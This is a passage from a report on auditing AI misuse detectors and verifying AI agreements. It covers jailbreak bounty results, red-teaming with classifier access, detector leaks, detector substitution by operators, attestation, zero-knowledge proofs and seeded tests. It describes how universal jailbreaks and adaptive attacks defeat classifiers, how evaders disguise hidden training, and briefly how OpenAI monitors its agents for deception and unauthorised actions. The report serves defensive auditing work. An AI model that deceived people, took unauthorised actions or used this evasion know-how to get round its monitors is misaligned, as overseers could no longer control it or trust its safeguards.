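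The last system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but testers found only one vulnerability in it, which is very little evidence. If it were as weak as the older design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The true improvement may still be large, particularly since the later campaigns gave participants practice questions and bigger rewards for universal jailbreaks. But the researchers also replaced half the questions, so the results aren't fully comparable. The evidence for the reduction in computing is much stronger because it doesn't depend on a few events.

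Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is also weaker evidence than it might seem. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, a rate as high as one every 580 hours would still leave a 5% chance of finding none in that time. Fifteen people working full time would get through 580 hours in a week.

The constant rate is too simple, because some people are much better at evading detectors than others. No participant in the bounty programme for the two-stage system in the third row found a jailbreak that got every question answered in about as much detail as the unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. An auditor who saw only the bounty results would have thought the system was stronger than it was.

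Attacks that get past a detector can also make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. A test should therefore grade the answers as well as count how many requests got through. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that lowers accuracy less.

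Grading the attacks is also difficult. Sharma and colleagues found that many answers in the first programme scored highly because they were long, and were much less useful than their scores implied. One report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the output. A customer could have exploited that fault even though the classifier worked. The auditor should count this as a failure if the claim is about the whole system, and record separately that the classifier detected the attack.

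### What outside testers could see

Government testers have had much more access than bounty hunters. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), pre-release versions of its classifiers. It also gave them versions of the model with no safeguards, with some, and with all of them, so they could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules, and let testers see the classifiers' scores during testing.

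With this access, the testers found a range of vulnerabilities, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic says one of these jailbreaks led it to restructure its safeguards, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

This is good evidence that access helps testers find failures, but an auditor can do little else with it. The account comes from the company whose detector was tested, and it omits the hours spent, the number of testers, the failure rate and which vulnerabilities testers could have found without the scores and documents. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of their system, but don't report what each found. An auditor who wants to rely on such work should ask for the testers'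 own reports, in confidence if necessary.

FAR.AI's leaderboard is more transparent about results for later models, and anyone can use it to compare the four chatbots. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they tested whole systems, so their results don't separate a detector's contribution from the chatbot's own refusals. They describe their test as a minimum standard that doesn't guarantee security.

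The leaderboard also left out "dynamic" attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique of this kind, which produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The leaderboard therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would withstand it. The two results are compatible because the leaderboard covers common attacks that anyone could assemble, while the Institute's result concerns an opponent who keeps adapting.

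*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. Current evaluations focus on the model and leave out some of the safeguards around it, including access controls and monitoring after release. The report recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Until there is a common standard, auditors will have to check how each test defines failure before comparing tests.

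### How long a secret detector stays secret

Testers who can see the detector's scores and design imitate an evader who has obtained the same information. Experts disagree about how likely such an evader is. Rahman and Tajdari, in their study of chip telemetry, call this case a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing its classifier. If they are right, the auditor can give most weight to results against evaders who haven't seen the detector, and treat the much lower detection rates against informed evaders as a reason to guard the detector closely.

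The opposing argument is that between rival states, an evader would normally know how the detector works, because neither state would trust a detector it couldn't examine. The inspected state would worry about false accusations, and the inspecting state would worry that the detector was too weak to catch anything. An agreement that let both states examine the detector would give an evader this knowledge without any need to steal it. Supporters of this view would publish the measurements and the algorithm, and keep secret only the timing of readings and the choice of samples. They would choose both at random for each audit, so knowing the last schedule wouldn't help a state predict the next one.

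Secret sampling works only if the evader can't keep up a disguise all the time. Suppose the detector always recognises undisguised training and never recognises it under a certain disguise. If a state uses the disguise 90% of the time, ten surprise checks have a 65% chance of catching it. At 99% the chance falls to about 10%, and no number of checks will catch a state that never drops the disguise. The public method therefore has to measure something that takes a lot of computing power to fake, such as a physical effect of the computation itself. A permanent disguise could then make a large commercial training run uneconomic, but a state that cares more about the result than the cost might still use one.

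The two sides also might not both need to see the detector. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, the inspected state runs a classifier that it can't read. But the classifier would run for years in a building that the inspected state controls, on hardware that its engineers have strong reasons to attack.

When a detector blocks requests, each refusal reveals something about where its limits are. An attacker can use those refusals to improve the next attempt without seeing the weights, as dynamic attacks do. A detector that flags requests to a reviewer without alerting the user reveals less, although an attacker can still learn something from a banned account.

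So an auditor who accepts a secret detector also has to ask how long it will stay secret. That depends on who has copies, whether former employees know how it works, what users can learn from its responses, and how often the operator replaces it. A 5% chance of a leak each quarter adds up to about a 34% chance of at least one leak within two years. If a leak would let an evader design a disguise that always works, this risk is about as bad as the 30% chance of a blind spot in the earlier treaty example. The evader may also know about the leak long before the auditor does.

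Replacing the detector after a leak helps only if the new one differs in ways that make known evasion methods less effective. Rahman and Tajdari's retrained classifier still did much worse on some unfamiliar disguises, and an evader who understood the old version would find the new one easier to evade.

The auditor can find out how much the detector's effectiveness depends on secrecy by running the adversarial test twice, once with testers who know only what a customer would and once with testers who have the detector's internals. If the second group takes nearly as long to evade the detector as the first, a leak would do little harm. If the first group fails for 1,000 hours and the second succeeds in ten, the auditor's conclusion holds only while the internals stay secret. The conclusion should then have an expiry date, and the operator should have to report any suspected leak before that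 date.

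## Confirming that the tested detector is the one in use

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software could recognise an official emissions test. One sign the software used was the steering wheel, which hardly moves while a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by measuring emissions while driving cars on ordinary roads.

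An operator could do something similar by giving the auditor a strict detector to test and running a lenient one on its customers. The error rates and red-teaming hours would then describe a detector that isn't in use. An honest operator could also create a mismatch by accident, for example if an update reached only some of its servers. The auditor therefore has to confirm four facts.

| Fact to confirm | How it could be false |
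|---|---|
| The same model is running | Customers' conversations go to a cheaper detector |
| It has the same settings | The weights are unchanged, but the operator has raised the threshold |
| All activity passes through it | Some servers answer customers without calling the detector |
| Its inputs are genuine | The detector receives a shortened copy of each conversation, or invented power readings |

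Confirming the first two facts wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, and that software changed its behavior when it detected a test. The auditor also has to remove anything that could reveal a test, such as a special account or a sudden burst of requests. A reviewer might find a switch like Volkswagen's in the ordinary code around a detector, but could miss one hidden in the detector's weights.

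### A published hash

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a detector would almost certainly change its hash completely, and with a modern formula nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The auditor calculates the detector's hash during the tests, and the operator publishes it. Later, the auditor compares the published hash with the hash of the file on the operator's servers. This takes very little computation, and the hash doesn't reveal the weights.

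Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not that the operator uses either of them. An operator could store the tested detector, hash it whenever the auditor asks, and run a different detector on customers' conversations. The hash is still useful as a reference for the stronger tools to compare against.

The auditor has to decide what the hash should cover. It should include the threshold, the list of exempted accounts, the code that prepares the text and, if the detector is a probe, the weights of the model whose activations it uses. Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a badly designed scheme can give two different models the same hash. This could happen if the scheme left the order of the weights vague to hide the model's architecture, or hashed the weights before the software compressed them for use.

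A threshold is a short number, so an outsider could discover it by hashing every plausible value until one matched the hash of the settings file. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and giving that number only to the auditor.

### Attestation from a secure enclave

Secure enclaves, which isolate a program from the owner of the machine, can link a hash to a running program. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The auditor then sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes.

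The signature shows that the report came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the report is new. The auditor compares the hashes with those of the software that passed review. Ideally, anyone can rebuild that software from public source code and get an identical file. Otherwise the auditor knows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of attestation below 5%, though this figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chips. Attestation also suits customers who don't allow anyone to keep their conversations, because the auditor checks the program and needs no record of what it processed.

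Attestation covers a detector's settings only if the hashes include them. An option set when a program starts can change what the program does without changing its file. According to Gloria Z, the security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design for private AI processing and found that incomplete measurement was a major source of vulnerabilities. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a more complete arrangement at Microsoft Azure, whose public attestation policy names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

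The report also describes the enclave only as it was at startup. If the weights arrive later, the software that loads them has to check their hash. Even then, someone who breaks into the operating system afterwards might replace a file. The software the auditor reviewed therefore has to prevent changes while it runs, for example by leaving out remote login.

It helps to put the detector, the guarded model and the code that connects them in one attested system. If the code sends every request through the detector before releasing an answer, the auditor can confirm that no conversation in that system skips the detector. The same code can ensure that the detector and the model receive the same text.

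All of this depends on the chip, because anyone who obtains its secret key, or the manufacturer's power to certify keys, can sign a false report without running the declared software. Gloria Z considers some physical attacks on enclaves fairly easy for a state that controls the building. An audit firm may reasonably assume that the company it is checking won't conspire with the chip's manufacturer. Under a treaty, however, the manufacturer may be based in one of the states under inspection, and that state's government could compel it to help falsify reports.

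### Two trials of enclaves for AI testing

Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and the nonprofit OpenMined tried out an enclave in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an arrangement in which Anthropic would supply a model and the Institute would supply test questions, without either seeing the other's material. Each side first published a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, checked the enclave, and sent the real files over encrypted connections.

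The trial was very small. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the Institute's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files and run the test. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it this way. It provided little evidence about how an enclave would withstand an attack, because neither the model nor the data was secret.

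In 2026, Google, OpenMined and several partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), presents the setup as cryptographic verification that both sides' material stays private.

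The technical report by Trask and colleagues describes what the evaluators from AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, still had to take on trust. They couldn't inspect everything that ran, because some of Google's code was proprietary and removing it would have taken too much engineering. They knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build used private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the company that owned the model and rented out the computers also vouched for what they were running.

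Neither trial was designed to confirm what customers use. An enclave can protect a test while the operator runs a different model everywhere else. To show that the tested model is the one in use, the servers that handle customers' conversations would have to produce attestations with the same hashes as the tested copy. Gloria Z notes that Apple, WhatsApp and Google already have private AI products built around attestation, and suggests that an auditor could run the same checks as a customer's device.

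### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The operator first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the detector's weights. For each input, the operator's computer turns every step of the detector's calculation into equations, records the intermediate results, and answers random mathematical challenges about the equations. A false step would make at least one answer wrong, except with negligible probability, and the auditor can check the answers without the weights.

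A cryptographic proof can show that the committed detector gave a particular score to a particular input. If the commitment includes the threshold, the proof also shows whether the detector flagged that input. The auditor has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, but not a chip manufacturer. However, the input could be a doctored copy of the conversation, and the operator may not have produced proofs for some conversations.

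Proofs have become much faster to produce. zkLLM, an older system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) used for comparison, needed more than six minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a faster system for larger models and also describes Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof | Size of the proof | Hides the weights |
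|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, and FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Solberg reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in ordinary use. For FlashProve, Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary installation takes to read the text.

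Solberg estimates that a proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for a million conversations of the same length would cost $64,000 and occupy about 1,070 graphics processors for a day. Proofs for 300 such conversations would cost about $19. Proofs for a small separate classifier would cost less than proofs for these models, but proofs for a probe might not, because they also have to cover the part of the guarded model that produces the activations the probe reads.

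Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that it would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public. An operator with a confidential detector would need a system like FlashProve.

The model covered by a proof may also differ from the one in ordinary use. AI systems usually calculate with rounded decimals, and the last digits can depend on how the computer groups the calculations. Proof systems such as Sable and FlashProve replace this rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Song objects that such a proof covers a substitute for the model that customers get.

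That objection is less serious for a detector if the operator is willing to run the whole-number version on all its traffic. The auditor would test that version and measure its error rates, so slight differences from an earlier version's scores wouldn't matter. Song instead proposes proving randomly chosen pieces of the original calculation, but with the default settings an operator could skip almost half of the computing and still pass.

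### Re-running randomly chosen records

An auditor with a copy of the tested detector can repeat some of the deployed detector's work. The operator records each input with the detector's score and the time. Every hour, it sends the auditor a hash of all the new records, so it can't alter them later without being caught. The auditor then picks records at random, runs the tested detector on those inputs and compares the scores. The selection has to come after the hash, because an operator that knew it in advance could run the tested detector on only those inputs.

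Suppose another detector handled 1% of the recorded items. By the same arithmetic as for test cases, the chance that 300 random records include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This assumes that the other detector always gives a visibly different result. If the two detectors agree on some items, re-running those items won't show which one is in use. The table shows how much such agreement matters.

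| Records another detector handled | Share of those with a different result | Chance that 300 re-runs expose it | Re-runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 20% | 45% | 1,497 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | About 300,000 |
| 0.01% | All | 3% | 29,956 |

The third row shows what an auditor might see when comparing flags instead of scores. Almost all traffic is harmless, so two very different detectors can agree on 99.9% of it because neither flags it. Their exact scores will usually differ, so comparing scores makes a substitution far easier to detect. The auditor still has to allow for small rounding differences between computers, and a substitute whose scores stay within that allowance will pass.

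The last row matters if the operator wants to protect one customer. A hundred conversations in a million could be an entire misuse campaign, and 300 re-runs would probably miss them. Increasing the number to 30,000 is affordable for most detectors, since each re-run costs about as much as the original scan. The auditor could also sample by customer instead of by conversation, so that a customer with a hundred conversations isn't lost among a million others.

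Storage and privacy are harder problems than computation. The auditor's program needs the original text, which an operator can't supply if the customer forbids retaining it. If the detector is secret, the auditor and operator also need a place to run it that they both trust. The operator could instead use zero-knowledge proofs for the selected records, but it would still have to keep the text until the auditor selected them.

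A mismatch can occur without cheating. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, gives the example of a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. If operators can dismiss every mismatch as a fault, the checks won't deter anyone, but treating every fault as a violation would wreck an agreement. Cankaya wants both sides to learn the typical causes of false alarms in advance and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations.

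### Activity that nobody recorded

If an operator honestly records a million conversations but serves another 10,000 from machines that have no detector, the auditor could re-run all million records and find nothing wrong. Attestation has the same gap. Gloria Z points out that the software managing a machine could start a second isolated system beside the attested one, and neither would have any information about the other.

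Nuclear inspectors have made this mistake before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how an inspection system designed mainly for declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system considerably because Iraq had come close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections.

Cankaya's proposal for data centres relies on network taps, simple devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Each tap hashes this data, signs the hash and sends only that to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching data into a sealed computing room. Computers there re-run the declared work to check whether it explains the traffic, and release only a result in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. If the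 operator used an unrecorded machine in the building to answer a customer, the answer would still have to leave through a tapped cable.

The taps have to be trustworthy too. Cankaya suggests building each one from several simple processors from different suppliers and comparing their hashes. Guards and sensors would monitor who enters the building, whether anyone changes the cabling, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. Even then, taps provide no information about buildings that the inspectors don't know exist.

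Inspectors can also limit the amount of hidden work by accounting for a site's total computing use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they estimate this total from power meters and similar sensors, then subtract the computing needed for the declared work. An operator might exaggerate the declared work to hide other work, so the inspectors would re-run a sample of it to check how much computing it takes.

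This works better against secret training than against secret conversations. Gloria Z considers a site with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the accounts missed 1% of that capacity, the missing computing would add up to 10²⁴ operations in roughly 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit on training in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. An error of 1% is therefore too large to enforce that limit. A hundred hidden conversations among a million similar ones would use about 0.01% of the computing, and a power meter is unlikely to reveal them. The auditor needs taps or attested software on every route to the customer to find them.

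Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues say engineers still have to design or identify suitable taps and sensors. Engineers also have to build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, and nobody has established how to confirm from the traffic between chips that a site ran only its declared work. Until there is substantial progress, Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware-based methods. Cankaya thinks ordinary components could in principle suffice, and aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. No working system has met that target yet.

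### What chip telemetry needs from the hardware

A detector that looks for hidden training depends on the fourth fact even more than a conversation scanner does. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gets its readings through software on the operator's machine. An operator that could replace those readings with a recording of earlier permitted work could hide a training run without having to disguise it.

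The inspectors would therefore need each reading to come from an identified chip, carry a signature the operator can't forge, and include a timestamp or random number that exposes old recordings. They would also need readings from every chip, and a rule for what happens when some are missing. If a sensor can fail for an hour without consequences, the operator can schedule forbidden work for that hour.

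An auditor-owned power probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's makes false readings harder to insert, but someone with access to the server could disconnect the probe, move it to another chip or add equipment that changes the power use. The probe therefore needs a sealed enclosure and regular inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the work still to be finished.

More detailed readings can also expose what the chip is processing. Gloria Z cites attacks that recovered secrets from a processor's performance counters, which record low-level events during a calculation. An operator might therefore allow one power reading a second but not a thousand. The inspectors should test the detector with exactly the readings the operator agrees to provide, because its error rates could be much worse with fewer readings.

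### Lessons from nuclear warhead inspection

Engineers have worked for decades on a device that two rival states could both trust to check whether a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, or at least plutonium suitable for one. A detailed radiation measurement could show this, but it could also reveal to the inspector how the warhead works. Their solution is an information barrier, a closed box that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light.

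The host, who owns the warhead, needs to know that the box will reveal nothing else and is safe to use near a weapon. The inspector needs to know that the green light depends on the measurement and not on a hidden switch. The inspector would have reason to doubt the light if the host built the box alone, and the host would have reason to fear a concealed transmitter if the inspector built it. The United Kingdom and Norway therefore designed one together, in a project that began in 2007, and kept it simple so that experts from both countries could understand every part.

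Even if both sides design the box together, someone could alter it after they approve the plans. The inspector usually can't take a box apart after it has measured a warhead, because it might contain secrets. One solution is for the host to supply several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. If the host has altered one of ten boxes, and the inspector uses one and dismantles the rest, the inspector has a 90% chance of finding the alteration. If the host has altered all ten, the inspector is certain to find it, provided that dismantling a box can reveal it.

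These devices come mainly from research projects. In the arms treaties that Baker reviewed, inspectors mostly made simple measurements to check what states had declared. So the treaties' good record, including no known major failures in their strongest inspection systems, isn't evidence that information barriers work against a determined cheat.

Dismantling a random sample could still be useful for checking network taps, power probes and enclosures. The operator would have to supply a batch before knowing which ones the inspectors would take apart, and an expert can compare a simple circuit with its plans. This would help less with complicated chips. Cankaya would distrust any processor from the other side even after an inspection, which is why the proposed taps compare results from several suppliers.

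Choosing one copy at random and examining the others doesn't help an inspector check the detector's learned model. All the copies have the same weights, which a hash can confirm without any random choice, so they also share any blind spot. Examining the other copies would only show the inspector the same numbers again, with no design specification to compare them to. The operator could train ten detectors separately and let the inspector choose one, but if they all learned from the same examples, they would probably miss many of the same things.

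## Checking the detector in live use and after changes

A detector that passed every test and hasn't changed since can still do worse on live traffic, because customers may misuse the AI system in ways that the tests didn't include. The operator's log is a poor place to look for misuse that the detector missed, because reviewers routinely open only the conversations it flags and record whether each one was misuse. A missed case gets into the log only if something else draws attention to it, such as a crime, a complaint or an outside researcher.

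In the earlier example with a million conversations, the log would contain about 1,095 flags, 95 of them confirmed. The log could be exactly the same if there were 1,000 cases of misuse and the detector missed 905 of them, so the auditor has to look outside the log to find missed cases.

### Random review of unflagged activity

Experts can read a random sample of unflagged conversations to look for missed misuse, but when misuse is rare, even a large sample may reveal little about the detector's miss rate. Suppose the detector left 100 million conversations unflagged last quarter, and experts read 3,000 of them and find no misuse. By the same arithmetic as for test cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that misuse makes up less than about 0.1% of the unflagged conversations, but that could still be nearly 100,000 missed cases. If the detector caught 900 cases in the same quarter, its miss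 rate could be anything from zero to 99%.

To bring the limit down to 100 missed cases, the experts would have to read about 3 million conversations without finding any misuse. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 25 to 30 people. They would also have to stay alert through dull work, because a reader who recognises only half of the misuse has to read twice as many conversations to support the same limit.

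A small random sample of unflagged conversations can reveal gross failures. If 1% of unflagged conversations were misuse, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 cases. But a small sample can't validate a detector of rare misuse.

AI reviewers can read far more than people can. In October 2026, OpenAI described a system that uses one to monitor its own AI agents for deception and unauthorised actions, rather than customers for misuse. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activation probes screen the agents' activity first, and the AI reviewer examines what they flag. The reviewer also gets a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. OpenAI does this because, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

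A 5% sample of 100 million unflagged items would contain 5 million. If the probes had missed 59 violations, the chance of the sample containing none of them would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A clean result would therefore limit the number of misses to 58 with about 95% confidence, provided that the AI reviewer recognises every violation it sees. If the reviewer misses the same violations as the probes, even sending it all 100 million items wouldn't reveal them. The auditor would therefore also want somebody else to examine a random sample of what the AI reviewer passes. This second check matters most for OpenAI's largest training runs and internal coding traffic, which skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

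### Activity just below the threshold

Banks use a method that takes less work to look for misses in their money-laundering detection systems. Their software might raise an alert when a customer's cash deposits in a week exceed a set amount. To find out whether that amount is too high, investigators examine a sample of customers just below it as if they had triggered an alert. If many look suspicious, the bank lowers the amount and repeats the check on customers just below the new one, until the investigators find very little.

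An auditor with access to a misuse detector's scores can do the same. The auditor picks a range of scores just below the threshold, randomly samples conversations from it, and mixes them with flagged conversations so that reviewers don't know which are which. If misuse is about as common just below the threshold as just above it, the operator has probably set the threshold too high. In a chain of classifiers, the auditor should repeat this at each stage, because a conversation that scores just below the first stage's threshold never gets a score from the next.

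Operators don't always act on the results. In 2018 US prosecutors brought criminal charges against the parent company of U.S. Bank, which had limited the number of alerts to what its staff could investigate. The bank also reviewed some transactions that fell below the alert threshold, and in one year 30% to 80% of those led to a report of suspicious activity. According to prosecutors, the bank stopped these reviews instead of investigating more alerts. An auditor should therefore receive the results directly and have a say in whether the reviews continue.

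The larger limitation is that these reviews find only near misses. In the invented example below, experts read 1,000 conversations from each of three ranges of scores.

| Score | Unflagged conversations | Misuse found in 1,000 | Estimated missed cases | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 20 | 200 | About 290 |
| Middling | 990,000 | 1 | 990 | About 4,700 |
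| Low | 99,000,000 | 0 | 0 | About 296,000 |

Lowering the threshold slightly would catch the roughly 200 cases in the first row. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the last row, where any conversations in the detector's blind spot would also fall.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test avoids the problem that real misuse is rare. The auditor places known cases of mock misuse in live activity without telling the operator which they are, then counts how many the operator catches. Unlike a test on a separate copy of the detector, this also tests the operator's routing, flag queue and reviewers, so it shows whether the whole system works on an ordinary day.

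For a chatbot, the auditor can open accounts as a normal customer would. The chatbot company's claim covered customers who send at least 100 forbidden requests, so each test account needs to send that many, mixed with harmless requests and spread over a realistic period. By the earlier arithmetic, if the detector catches all of 59 such accounts, the result would support the claimed 5% limit on misses. The accounts shouldn't share a payment card, network address or writing style, because an operator that recognised one could then find the rest. The operator's management has to agree to the tests in advance, but the staff who handle flags shouldn't know when they are running.

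Seeded tests are harder to arrange for chips. If a data centre rents out computing time, inspectors could rent some through an ordinary customer and start a disguised training run. A closed military site has no outside customers, and its operator would know about any job the inspectors brought in.

The tests also have to be harmless. The auditor's software can delete the chatbot's answers before anyone reads them, and specialists can choose requests whose answers would add nothing to public knowledge. But the requests should still count as misuse under the claim, or the detector would be right to pass them. The operator's response can also do harm, for example if its staff report a mock customer to the police. One person outside the detection team could hold a sealed list of the test accounts and open it only in such an emergency.

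The auditor should score each stage separately. Suppose that, of 100 mock customers, 3 use a route that skips the detector, the detector flags 90 of the other 97, and reviewers confirm 81 of those 90. The detector misses 7 of the 97 customers it scans, or about 7%, but the operator misses 19 of the 100. Reporting only the detector's miss rate would leave out 12 of those 19 customers: the 3 who skipped the detector and the 9 whom it flagged but reviewers did not confirm.

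Forensic laboratories already use this kind of test. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, quality-control staff prepare mock cases and mix them into the ordinary workload. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the staff submitted 973 samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. So people who handle real cases every day can sometimes spot a fake, even one prepared by colleagues who know the work. An auditor could ask reviewers to note any flag they suspect is a test, then calculate the results with and without those cases.

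The same laboratory's firearms results show why the scoring rules matter. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman et al., 2022) covers 51 mock cases in which examiners reached 570 conclusions. The study found no wrong answers, but the examiners called the evidence inconclusive in 40.3% of the comparisons where the true answer was a match or a non-match. Whether that counts as a perfect record depends on how the laboratory scores inconclusive answers. For a misuse detector, the equivalent of an inconclusive answer is a flag that a reviewer neither confirms nor dismisses. The chatbot company's claim requires a confirmed flag, so the auditor should count a mock customer with only unresolved flags as a miss.

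Like any other test that somebody has to write, seeded tests leave out the kinds of misuse that the auditor hasn't thought of.

### Comparing the detector with an independent source

To find real misuse rather than invented test cases, the auditor needs a second source, such as police investigations, employee reports or another detector running on the same traffic. The auditor can then check how many of the cases from that source were also caught by the detector being audited. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

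Suppose the detector finds 80 real cases in a quarter, the other source finds 50, and 40 cases are on both lists. The detector caught 40 of the 50 cases that the other source found, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all cases, its 80 cases are 80% of the total:

estimated total = 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

The detector therefore missed about 20 cases, a miss rate of 20%. The two lists together contain 90 different cases, so the calculation implies another 10 that neither source found. Because the estimate rests on only 50 cases, the miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%, allowing for chance.

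The calculation assumes that the other source is just as likely to find a case whether or not the detector catches it. This assumption fails if both sources tend to miss the same kinds of cases. If another 60 cases were invisible to both, the true total would be 160 and the detector would have missed half of them. But both lists would be the same as before, so the detector's estimated miss rate would still be 20%, and the estimate for the other source would also be too low.

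The comparison can also make the detector's miss rate look much too high. If the detector blocks a request for help with a cyber-attack, the attack may never happen, and the police will have nothing to find. Their list would then consist mostly of attacks the detector missed. The comparison works best with a source that records the attempts themselves, or with a detector that raises flags without blocking anything.

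### How independent is a second detector?

Another detector is often the easiest source to add, but it may fail on the same cases as the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor's AI shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The components include the underlying model, its training data, the software around it and the computers it runs on. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, since an adversary can choose which weakness to attack. The table applies their grades to three possible second detectors.

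| Second detector | Control | Components | Evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another team at the operator runs a classifier built on the same model and reads the operator's logs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A firm paid by the operator runs another vendor's model on the operator's logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| An auditor appointed and paid by a regulator runs another vendor's model on logs that outsiders can check for changes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

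If either side refuses to disclose its components, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade on that question at 1, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". An auditor could apply this rule to OpenAI's AI reviewer by asking which model it runs on and whether the agents it monitors run on a closely related one.

They also give a formula for how often two detectors miss the same case. If each has a miss rate of p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

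chance that both miss = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

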